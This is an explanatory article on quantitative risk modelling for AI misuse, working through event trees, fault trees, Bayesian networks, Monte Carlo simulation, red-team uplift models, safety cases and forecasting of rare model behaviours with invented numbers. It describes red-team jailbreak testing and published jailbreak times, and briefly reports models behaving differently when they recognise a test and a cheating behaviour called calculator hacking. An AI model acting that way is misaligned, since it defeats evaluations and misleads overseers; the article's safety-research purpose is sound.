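# Quantitative risk assessment for AI deployment and what it assumes about safeguards

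## How a quantitative risk model is built

A quantitative risk model estimates how often an activity will lead to a particular harm and how bad that harm will be. The analyst splits the path to the harm into steps and assigns a number to each. Engineers developed the method in the nuclear and aerospace industries, where the worst accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. Researchers have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence, for instance to estimate how often people will use an AI model to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. A company that deploys such an AI model uses safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop the harm, such as account screening, training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous exchanges), monitoring, and isolation from networks. The analyst's assumptions about these safeguards can change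 the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely that is, and what the consequences are if it does. One answer to all three is a triplet, made up of a scenario $s_i$, its likelihood $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$. Risk, on their definition, is the whole set:

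$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

A risk scenario in this sense is one described path from a source of danger to a specific harm.

Many engineers use a simpler definition of risk. TU Delft's textbook *Definition of Risk* gives the common version, probability multiplied by consequence, which gives risk as a single figure in, say, euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years both average one death a year, but few people would prepare for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep a whole curve, built by ordering the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adding up the likelihoods of all scenarios at least that bad.

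Kaplan and Garrick also gave separate names to two ideas that are both called "probability". A frequency is a count per trial or per year, which someone could in principle measure by repeating the activity many times. A probability is a degree of confidence. An analyst can therefore hold a probability about a frequency, for example by being 90% confident that an accident happens less than once in fifty years. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the objection that data are too scarce for probabilities, because on their definitions scarce data are the reason to use them.

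Their account introduces safeguards early. The ocean is a hazard whether or not anyone crosses it, but the risk of crossing is great in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*. They wrote risk symbolically as hazard divided by safeguards, and concluded that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to AI. They divide risk modeling into scenario building, which sets out the steps between hazard and harm, and risk estimation, which estimates the likelihood of those steps and the damage they would cause. A model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities is an input to this process, but they note that much of what developers have published as risk assessment stops at the score.

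### One event tree, step by step

An event tree starts with the event that sets off a scenario, called the initiating event. It then splits at each safeguard or later step, with one branch if it works and another if it fails. The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary company that offers an AI model to the public.

Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to misuse the model for an attack that could do grave damage. Account screening first turns away customers the company cannot verify. A classifier then reads the exchange and blocks dangerous ones. Finally, staff and software monitor how customers use the model and close suspicious accounts before attackers get what they need. Screening fails to stop 0.5 of the attempts, the classifier 0.05 of those that reach it, and monitoring 0.2 of those that reach it. Each of these figures is a safeguard failure probability, the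 chance that a safeguard in force does not stop an attempt. An attempt that gets through all three has had the model's help, and it then causes the harm with probability 0.01, since an attacker with good instructions still has to carry them out.

| Where the attempt ends | Calculation | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Account screening stops it | 200 × 0.5 | 100 |
| The classifier stops it | 100 × 0.95 | 95 |
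| Monitoring stops it | 5 × 0.8 | 4 |
| It gets the model's help and causes no harm | 1 × 0.99 | 0.99 |
| It gets the model's help and causes harm | 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 |

The rows add up to 200, as they should. The last one is the product along a single path through the tree:

$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

That is one harmful event a century, on average. Now assume that every safeguard fails. Only the first and last factors remain, and the answer is $200 \times 0.01 = 2$ harmful events a year. In Kaplan and Garrick's fraction, the hazard is 2 a year and the safeguards divide it by 200. (The divisor matches the number of attempts by coincidence.)

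Both results are frequencies, so one of them can exceed 1. If harmful events arrive independently at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, which is just under 1% when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 86% when $\lambda$ is 2.

The tree supplies only the likelihood in the triplet, so the damage has to be estimated separately. If nine in ten harmful events cost a million dollars and the tenth costs a billion, losses of at least a million dollars have a frequency of 0.01 a year, and losses of at least a billion have a frequency of 0.001. Those two points make a crude risk curve. The average loss is about a million dollars a year, nearly all of it from the billion-dollar events, which happen on average once in a thousand years.

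Some of the attackers whom the company turns away will go ahead without AI. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system, and uplift is the increase over that baseline in an attacker's chance of success, the number of attempts or the damage done. The example counts every harm that follows an assisted attempt, including harm the attacker would have caused alone, so its 0.01 does not measure uplift.

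### Fault trees, AND and OR

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree to lay out the sequence and a fault tree beneath each branch to show how the safeguard there could fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of accidents at American nuclear plants was the first to use the two together on a large scale.

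For an AND gate the rule is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. If $A$ makes no difference to $B$, the two are independent and the rule shrinks to $P(A) \times P(B)$. For an OR gate with independent causes $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the rule is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Suppose the classifier misses a dangerous request either because the attacker has disguised it (probability 0.03) or because the attacker wrote it in a language the classifier handles badly (0.02). The OR gate gives $1 - 0.97 \times 0.98 = 0.0494$, close enough to the 0.05 in the event tree. Analysts often just add the probabilities when they are small, which here gives 0.05. Adding doesn't work when the probabilities are large. Two causes at 0.6 each add up to 1.2, which is impossible, and the correct figure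 is 0.84.

AND gates make layered safeguards look strong on paper. In the example, no safeguard stops more than 95% of attempts and one stops only half, yet together the three let through one attempt in 200.

Touzet and colleagues recommend fault trees partly because they are informative even without numbers. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the outcome. The fault tree above has two, each with three failures: screening fails, monitoring fails, and the classifier misses either a disguised request or one in the wrong language. An unguarded second way into the model, such as an old interface that nobody connected to the safeguards, would be a cut set with a single member. If one attempt in a hundred came in that way, it would produce 2 assisted attempts a year, compared with about 1 through the guarded route.

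### Bayesian networks and linked failures

Multiplying the probabilities in the event tree is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. The 0.2 for monitoring has to be the failure rate among attempts that got past the classifier, and a company that tests its safeguards separately doesn't measure that rate.

Suppose the company has tested the classifier and the monitoring separately, each on the full mix of attempts that pass screening, and found 0.05 and 0.2. Suppose also that one in ten of those attempts comes from a skilled attacker. Skilled attackers beat the classifier 32% of the time and monitoring 65% of the time. The figures for everyone else are 2% and 15%. These rates average out to exactly the 0.05 and 0.2 that the tests found. But the chance that both safeguards fail is

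$$0.1 \times 0.32 \times 0.65 + 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.15 = 0.0235$$

and not the 0.01 that comes from multiplying the averages. The estimate of harm rises from 0.01 to 0.0235 events a year, although no test result has changed. What happens is that the classifier sorts the attackers. Of the attempts that get past it, 64% are skilled, up from 10%, and monitoring fails on 47% of them instead of 20%.

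A Bayesian network represents such links as a graph of variables, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. Here "attacker skill" would point to "classifier fails" and "monitoring fails", and each of those two would have a table giving its probability of failure at each level of skill. The analyst can also reason against the direction of the arrows, for example by inferring from a classifier failure that the attacker is probably skilled. This lets the analyst use a new observation, such as an incident or the result of an exercise in which testers play the attacker, to update the rest of the model.

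The technique quickly becomes laborious. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs a table of 1,024 rows, and for AI somebody has to fill many of those rows by judgement. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it has no direct way to represent two sides reacting to each other. Touzet and colleagues illustrate the practical effect with phishing, where an attacker whose first hundred messages fail learns from them how to write the next one. An analyst who treats the messages as identical, independent trials will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

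### Monte Carlo simulation for uncertain inputs

So far each input has been a single number, but nobody knows the true values that precisely. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution instead. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, works through the tree, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the inputs make the final estimate.

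Suppose three inputs in the running example are uncertain: the number of attempts, the classifier's failure probability and the chance that an assisted attempt causes harm. For each, the analyst is 90% confident that the true value lies between a third of the stated figure and three times that figure. Each input is given a lognormal distribution, the usual choice when errors come as ratios. The simulated results then have a median of 0.01 harmful events a year, as before, and a 90% range from about 0.0015 to 0.067. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this range is a probability statement about a frequency. The mean is about 0.02, because high draws raise the average more than low draws reduce it. A company that published only the median would therefore report about half the harmful events it should expect.

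That calculation assumes that the three errors are unrelated. They may well be related, because a more capable model could attract more attackers, give each of them better help and write more convincing disguises for their requests. If the three inputs rose and fell in perfect step, the 90% range would widen to between 0.0004 and 0.27. Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume independence between parameters and that the assumption is rarely justified. They explain that modellers make it because the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from ten with five parameters, as in the running example, to forty-five with ten. Touzet and colleagues warn that no number of simulation draws makes up for badly chosen distributions.

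### From 0.01 to 2

The three safeguard numbers account for the entire difference between one harmful event a century and two a year. People may distrust the lower figure for different reasons, and each reason requires different evidence.

One reason is uncertainty about how well a safeguard works when it is in force. The classifier's 0.05 may come from a test whose testers were less inventive or less patient than real attackers. If the true figure is 0.1, the estimate doubles.

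A separate risk is a compliance failure, in which a safeguard that the plan requires is not in force. For example, an engineer may have switched the classifier off for one customer or connected it wrongly after an update. A test of the classifier cannot show how common these failures are, because the tester makes sure that it is running. While the classifier is off, the tree gives 0.2 harmful events a year, twenty times the original figure.

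The remaining doubt is about the scenarios the tree omits. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had argued that the real list of scenarios is endless, that any analyst's list is finite, and that the scenario to worry about is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed adding a category called "other", with its own probability, which the analyst would base partly on the fact that nothing in that category had happened yet. For AI, the list may leave out a great deal. Participants in the expert workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that many present methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk, since they cover a few chosen scenarios out of a very large number. A lower bound can still help a company decide which safeguard to improve, but it is poor evidence that a deployment is safe.

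### What the law asks for

Two sets of rules now call for this kind of risk assessment but don't prescribe a method. The European one is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the Code.

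In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Measure 3.3 commits signatories to model each systemic risk (broadly, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. The glossary explains "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and names no technique. Under Measure 3.4, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be a probability distribution or simply a word such as "moderate". A company could apparently comply without drawing an event tree. The Code is more specific about safeguards. When signatories evaluate them, they must consider how far the safeguards work as planned and how far they have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". They must also allow for these possibilities in the safety margin they use when deciding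 whether a risk is acceptable.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the law requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), adds that developers must be more open about how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues describe a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. In their reading, both the European rules and the Californian law leave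 the details of method largely undefined, and researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

Modellers therefore have to decide what to use in place of the 0.5, the 0.05 and the 0.2. Some take the failure probabilities from tests, so in the running example they would report about 0.01 harmful events a year. Where no suitable test exists, a modeller can get the numbers from experts through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Some researchers think the evidence can't support figures this precise, and prefer to place the risk in broad bands or describe it in words.

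## Models that credit safeguards with their tested strength

If modellers assume that every safeguard fails, the running example gives an estimate of 2 harmful events a year, whether a company's safeguards are excellent or poor. The company therefore cannot use the estimate to decide whether a better classifier is worth the cost. If modellers instead credit safeguards with the strength they showed in tests, the estimate changes when the safeguards improve.

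Developers also need such an estimate more than they used to. If a model is too weak to help an attacker much, its developer can argue that it is safe on that basis alone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) holds that once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs explicit mitigations to prevent their misuse. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four companies say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they have added safeguards in response. The post describes the evidence OpenAI and Anthropic published for their safeguards as decent, but not a full valid safety case.

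A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

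### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how much time they add to an attacker's work. Experts on the threat first write harmful requests that represent the help an attacker would want. A red team, people paid to play the attacker, then tries to get the guarded model to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer combines these curves into one trend and extends it beyond the hours tested.

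Some safeguards, such as account bans and classifiers, are hard to test together. If the developer kept closing red-teamers' accounts, the red-teamers would spend their time opening new ones, and the test would reveal little about the classifier. In the main test, the developer instead tells a red-teamer when a ban would have happened and adds hours to that person's total. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

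A delay reduces harm only if it makes some attackers give up, so the next step needs an estimate of their patience. Let $a$ be the number of attempts a year, $D$ the average damage when one succeeds, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers will spend, and $p(t)$ the chance that an attacker who spends time $t$ succeeds. The expected damage per year is then

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

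The analyst works this out with $p_{\text{none}}$, the success curve without the AI assistant, and again with $p_{\text{post}}$, the curve with the guarded assistant. The difference between the two results is the uplift. (The paper prints the unguarded assistant's curve, $p_{\text{pre}}$, in the formula for risk without AI, apparently by mistake.) The red team's hours enter through the rule

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

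Here $Q$ is the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time, so $r$ requests take $r/Q$ without safeguards. $E(r)$ is the extra time the attacker needs to evade the safeguards for all $r$ requests. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but takes longer to reach it.

The paper's text gives no values for these inputs, so the table below uses invented ones that fit the running example. Suppose the red team's curves imply that extracting one month's worth of help takes three months and extracting three months' worth takes twelve.

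| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Chance of success without AI | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Harmful events a year from 200 attempts | | 0.12 | 2 | 0.36 |

Attackers who spend a year on the guarded model do as well as those who spend three months on the unguarded one. Those who spend only a month get about ten days' worth of help, which the example treats as useless. The uplift is $0.36 - 0.12 = 0.24$ harmful events a year. The earlier risk curve gives an average of about \$100 million in damage per event, so the uplift adds \$24 million of expected damage a year.

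Clymer and colleagues compare this output with a threshold, $T$, and the developer deploys only if the estimate is below it. Here a company could deploy if it had set $T$ at \$30 million, but not if it had set it at \$10 million. The safeguards cut harm from 2 events a year to 0.36, which is equivalent to a combined failure probability of 0.18 in an event tree. The figure in the original tree was 0.005 because its safeguards ended most attempts outright, whereas these only gradually discourage attackers.

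Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but write that a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by entering more attempts than anyone expects. A larger difficulty is that the safeguard test provides only $E(r)$. Expert judgement provides the number of attackers, their patience, the damage they would do and their chance of success without AI, so the risk estimate can be very uncertain even when the red-team result is precise.

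Safeguards can also weaken after release, when many more people look for weaknesses. The developer in the safety case therefore keeps the red team working and promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues checked that promise with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for any request, suddenly appears. Attackers already at work keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. With the example settings, risk took three months to pass $T$, so a one-month response was fast enough. In the table's terms, the frequency would climb from 0.36 towards 2, and the developer would have to act before it rose too far. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and say that the argument fails if an attacker could cause the harm within days, a problem they leave open.

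### How sure the whole argument can be

The comparison with $T$ means little if one of the claims behind it is wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify this doubt. In their method, an assessor gives each part of the argument a probability of being true and combines these into a level of confidence in the conclusion. Their example is an inability argument about cyberattacks, in which the developer claims that the model would give attackers no uplift in conventional attacks "even absent safeguards". The example therefore gives safeguards no credit, but the method applies to any safety case.

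They worked through a fragment with seven components, treating them as independent and all necessary. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the confidence $c$ in each component must satisfy

$$c^7 = 0.95, \qquad c = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

A more cautious method adds the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences. Dividing a total doubt of 0.05 equally among seven components gives each a doubt of $0.05/7 \approx 0.007$, which again means 99.3% confidence. An assessor who was only 95% sure of each component would have 70% confidence in the whole by multiplying, or 65% by adding doubts.

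Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be very hard to reach, especially where a component depends on a judgement about the future. They use 95% as an illustration, not as a rule for deployment. Developers of advanced AI have no standards that set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, as makers of cars and aircraft software do.

Clymer and colleagues' safety case rests on about ten claims that need separate evidence. Someone who was 95% sure of each, and thought them independent, would be 60% sure that all ten hold. If a claim is false, the risk may still be below $T$, because conservative choices elsewhere in the model may compensate for the error. The other 40% is therefore not the chance that risk exceeds $T$, let alone the chance of a disaster. But a developer who reports an estimate below $T$ should also report how uncertain the estimate is. Barrett and colleagues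 note that arguments with several independent lines of support for the same claim might do better.

One doubt they examined is that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. They asked 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely that doubt was to hold up. The average answer was 67%, and it varied by about 6 points between repeated runs. The small variation shows only that the method gives consistent answers. The doubt still matters for Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which depends on a developer restricting access to a profitable product within a month if nothing else works.

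### One try and one attacker

Suppose a classifier stops 99.9% of the dangerous messages in a test. An attacker who can send 1,000 of them, each with the same independent chance of getting through, will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The probability is 10% after 100 tries and 99% after 5,000. A failure rate per try is therefore different from a failure rate per attacker, and an event tree that starts from attackers needs the rate per attacker.

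The 0.05 in the running example is the failure probability for a whole attempt, however many messages it involves. Suppose the company measured a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 messages and got 0.05 by assuming 100 messages per attempt. If real attackers send 1,000 per attempt, the classifier fails to stop 39% of attempts, and the estimate of harm rises from 0.01 to about 0.08 events a year.

Tries are not independent in practice, so the formula can overstate or understate how many attackers succeed. If a tenth of attackers succeed on 1% of tries and the rest never do, the average is still one success in 1,000 tries, but after 1,000 tries each, only 10% of attackers have succeeded, rather than the 63% the formula gives. Attackers who learn from each failure, or who can copy a method that worked for someone else, do better than the formula implies.

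*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that the ranking of attack methods can reverse as the number of tries grows, because success rates rise faster for some methods than for others. A developer who ranks threats by their success on a single try may therefore concentrate on the wrong ones. The paper addresses this by using a small number of tries to estimate how fast a method's success rate rises, then using that estimate to predict its success over many tries.

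Clymer and colleagues' measurement in hours avoids much of the problem because it includes the time spent on failed attempts. It also reflects the effect of account bans, which limit how many messages an attacker can send before having to start again, even though they may not improve a classifier's miss rate.

### From a small test to a large deployment

The same arithmetic applies across all users. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will appear about a thousand times in a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such behaviours before release.

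They start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. A query that draws a refusal today may draw a harmful answer once in ten thousand repeats, and they call that chance its elicitation probability. The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often carry most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues measure how the top of the range rises as the sample grows. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. (It is unrelated to the request rate $Q$ above.) Their forecasting rule amounts to

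$$-\log Q_p(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Suppose, for example, that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the rule it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in $n$. It will be 2.67 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.78 for the one-in-100,000 query, giving elicitation probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017. The developer has tested only a thousand queries and seen no harmful answer in normal use, but can expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that elicits a harmful answer about once in sixty repeats.

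Jones and colleagues then use the OR-gate rule to combine the queries' individual probabilities into the chance of at least one harmful answer. They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using small sets of queries to forecast results on much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close. The average error for those forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

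Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a quantity that can vary by many powers of ten, but an error of that size would move the running example from 0.01 to 0.1. The conditions were also easier than those of a real deployment. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, both came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to what the model did. Jones and colleagues state these limits.

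Researchers have since extended the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to forecast results for the other 70%, and reports good agreement. The set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of the same request in both parts, which probably made forecasting easier. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training the agents themselves so that a small sample gives a better forecast of their worst failures, instead of changing the statistics.

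Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecast rates of model misbehaviour with the rates observed after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had OpenAI's unreleased model write the next reply to each. An automated grader counted replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, first in these simulations and later in real traffic. The frequency of 13 kinds of prohibited content changed by at least half, and the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them, compared with 7 for predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

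The largest forecasting error was for a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although the forecasts did better for the behaviours that changed most.

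OpenAI now uses the method in its safety review before release. But most of the work concerned ordinary ChatGPT conversations and left out customers who use the model through the API. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation loses resolution for the very rare events that dominate a catastrophic risk. The simulation's figures for everyday misbehaviour are therefore much better evidence than anything it could provide about a few determined attackers.

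### Published times

The UK AI Security Institute has measured safeguard strength by how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get answers about hacking from OpenAI's then newest ChatGPT model.

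Safeguard strength varies between companies and between kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the Institute's red team, gives jailbreak times of about half an hour for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. For requests that companies guard less carefully, the time was about ten minutes. A company that tests only its best-guarded category therefore cannot apply the result to other categories.

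These times show how long skilled specialists needed to get past the safeguards, not how likely the safeguards are to fail. In the uplift model, each is at most one point on the evasion curve. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it. Six hours would add less than a tenth to two working weeks, so if novices could do what the Institute's team did, the safeguards would barely slow them down. A developer who wanted to claim a long delay would have to show that novices need far longer, that bans delay them substantially, or that the company closes holes before an attacker can finish using them. The published times provide no evidence on any of these points.

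### When a test result carries over

According to Clymer and colleagues, a test result holds in deployment only if the requests in the test represent what attackers would ask for. That is hard to ensure when there are many routes to harm, so they suggest testing the easiest ones, reasoning that attackers who cannot get help with those will not get help with harder ones.

The red team must also be at least as good as the attackers. In the safety case, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. They get every resource that an attacker would have. But they only have to match a novice, defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than \$30,000. The argument doesn't cover well-funded groups. In the earlier calculation with two kinds of attacker, most of the attempts that got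 past the classifier came from skilled attackers, so a model restricted to novices could leave out most of the risk.

The safeguards in the test have to match those in use, or be weaker. The main difference Clymer and colleagues allow is in when the safeguards are updated. In deployment, the developer updates them every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a working jailbreak could fulfil the whole list of requests in a day, but experts judge that a novice attacker would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. The test therefore also triggers an update after every three fulfilled requests, which Clymer and colleagues consider a fair match.

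Another condition is that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Models sometimes recognise a test and act differently. Williams and colleagues found that this happened far more often in traditional evaluations than in real traffic, while their simulation, which used real conversations, produced a rate close to that of real traffic. The safeguards must also stay switched on.

All these conditions can change after release, so the proposals include monitoring. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team at work for months, pay outsiders who report jailbreaks and watch the places where people share or sell them. The developer would update the uplift model with each new result and act before the estimate reaches $T$. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as a warning of how close the model is to a serious failure. Williams and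 colleagues repeat their measurements after release, which shows how far off the last forecast was.

Safety engineers have criticised this style of argument. Feakins and colleagues write that AI safety cases mostly justify a system by the developer's failure to find problems at the point of deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. The objection is stronger against what Clymer and colleagues propose for the period before release than for the period after, when the developer never stops testing. Before release it is stronger because the hours a red team spends don't show how the company trained the model or whether it could have made the model less dangerous to begin with.

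The European Code of Practice requires a safety margin, which has to allow for such doubts about safeguards. The forecasting results give some idea of how large it might have to be. A company that estimated 0.01 harmful events a year and allowed for a tenfold error would have to ask whether 0.1 a year was acceptable.

Clymer and colleagues prefer to build caution into the inputs, but they warn that too much of it amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies needlessly. Caution accumulates quickly across inputs. If the company tripled each of the three uncertain inputs in the Monte Carlo example, its estimate would rise 27-fold, to 0.27 events a year. Its central estimate would then equal the top of the simulated range when all three errors moved together.

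## Models that rely on expert judgement of safeguards

A red team can test a classifier that a company has built, but it cannot test a law that has not passed or find out how many people would try to start an epidemic if a chatbot could coach them. Clymer and colleagues already leave the number of attackers and their patience to expert judgement. Other researchers ask experts to estimate the risk itself, once without safeguards and once under a stated safeguard policy, and take the difference as the effect of the policy.

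In the running example, the company would ask a panel how many harmful events to expect each year if anyone could use the unguarded model, and how many with screening, the classifier and monitoring all in place. It would not need a separate failure probability for each safeguard. If the median answers were 2 and 0.1, the safeguards would reduce the risk by a factor of 20 in the panel's judgement, compared with a factor of 200 in the event tree.

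### Forecasts with a condition attached

A conditional forecast is the probability someone assigns to an event, assuming something else is true. The panel estimates $P(H \mid C)$, the probability of harm $H$ if AI has capability $C$, and then $P(H \mid C, S)$, the probability if safeguard policy $S$ is also in place. People who disagree about when AI will gain the capability can still compare their views on what would follow.

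A consistent forecaster's conditional answers also have to fit that person's overall estimate:

$$P(H) = P(C)\,P(H \mid C) + \big(1 - P(C)\big)\,P(H \mid \text{not } C)$$

If someone thinks the capability has a 10% chance of arriving, and that the annual risk is 1.5% with it and 0.2% without it, they must put the overall annual risk at 0.33%.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because they can't be checked if the condition never comes true. They can also mix the effect of a safeguard with what its existence suggests about the world. For example, a respondent told to assume that every major economy has made DNA suppliers screen their customers may reason that governments would have acted only after a frightening incident, and may raise their risk estimate for that reason.

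### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Expert elicitation is meant to get more information from a panel than a simple vote would. One widely used procedure is IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates, usually without names, and the experts discuss why they differ. The purpose of the discussion is to expose misread questions and share evidence, and the experts do not have to reach a consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these.

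The facilitator asks each expert for the lowest plausible value of an uncertain quantity, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Suppose one expert's best guess for the failure probability of the classifier in the running example is 0.05, with a range from 0.02 to 0.1, and the expert is 60% confident in that range. To compare experts, the facilitator rescales every range to the same confidence level, such as 90%. The usual rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by $90/60 = 1.5$, which gives a range from 0.005 to 0.125.

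The table shows invented best guesses from a panel of five. The last two rows put the panel's figure into the event tree, with the other inputs unchanged.

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Expert B | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Expert C | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expert D | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expert E | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.062 |
| Harmful events a year, using the median | 0.01 | 0.01 |
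| Harmful events a year, using the mean | 0.028 | 0.012 |

In the first round, the estimate differs almost threefold depending on whether the median or the mean is used. The median doesn't reflect how extreme the pessimists are, while one pessimist can strongly influence the mean. After the discussion, the choice makes little difference.

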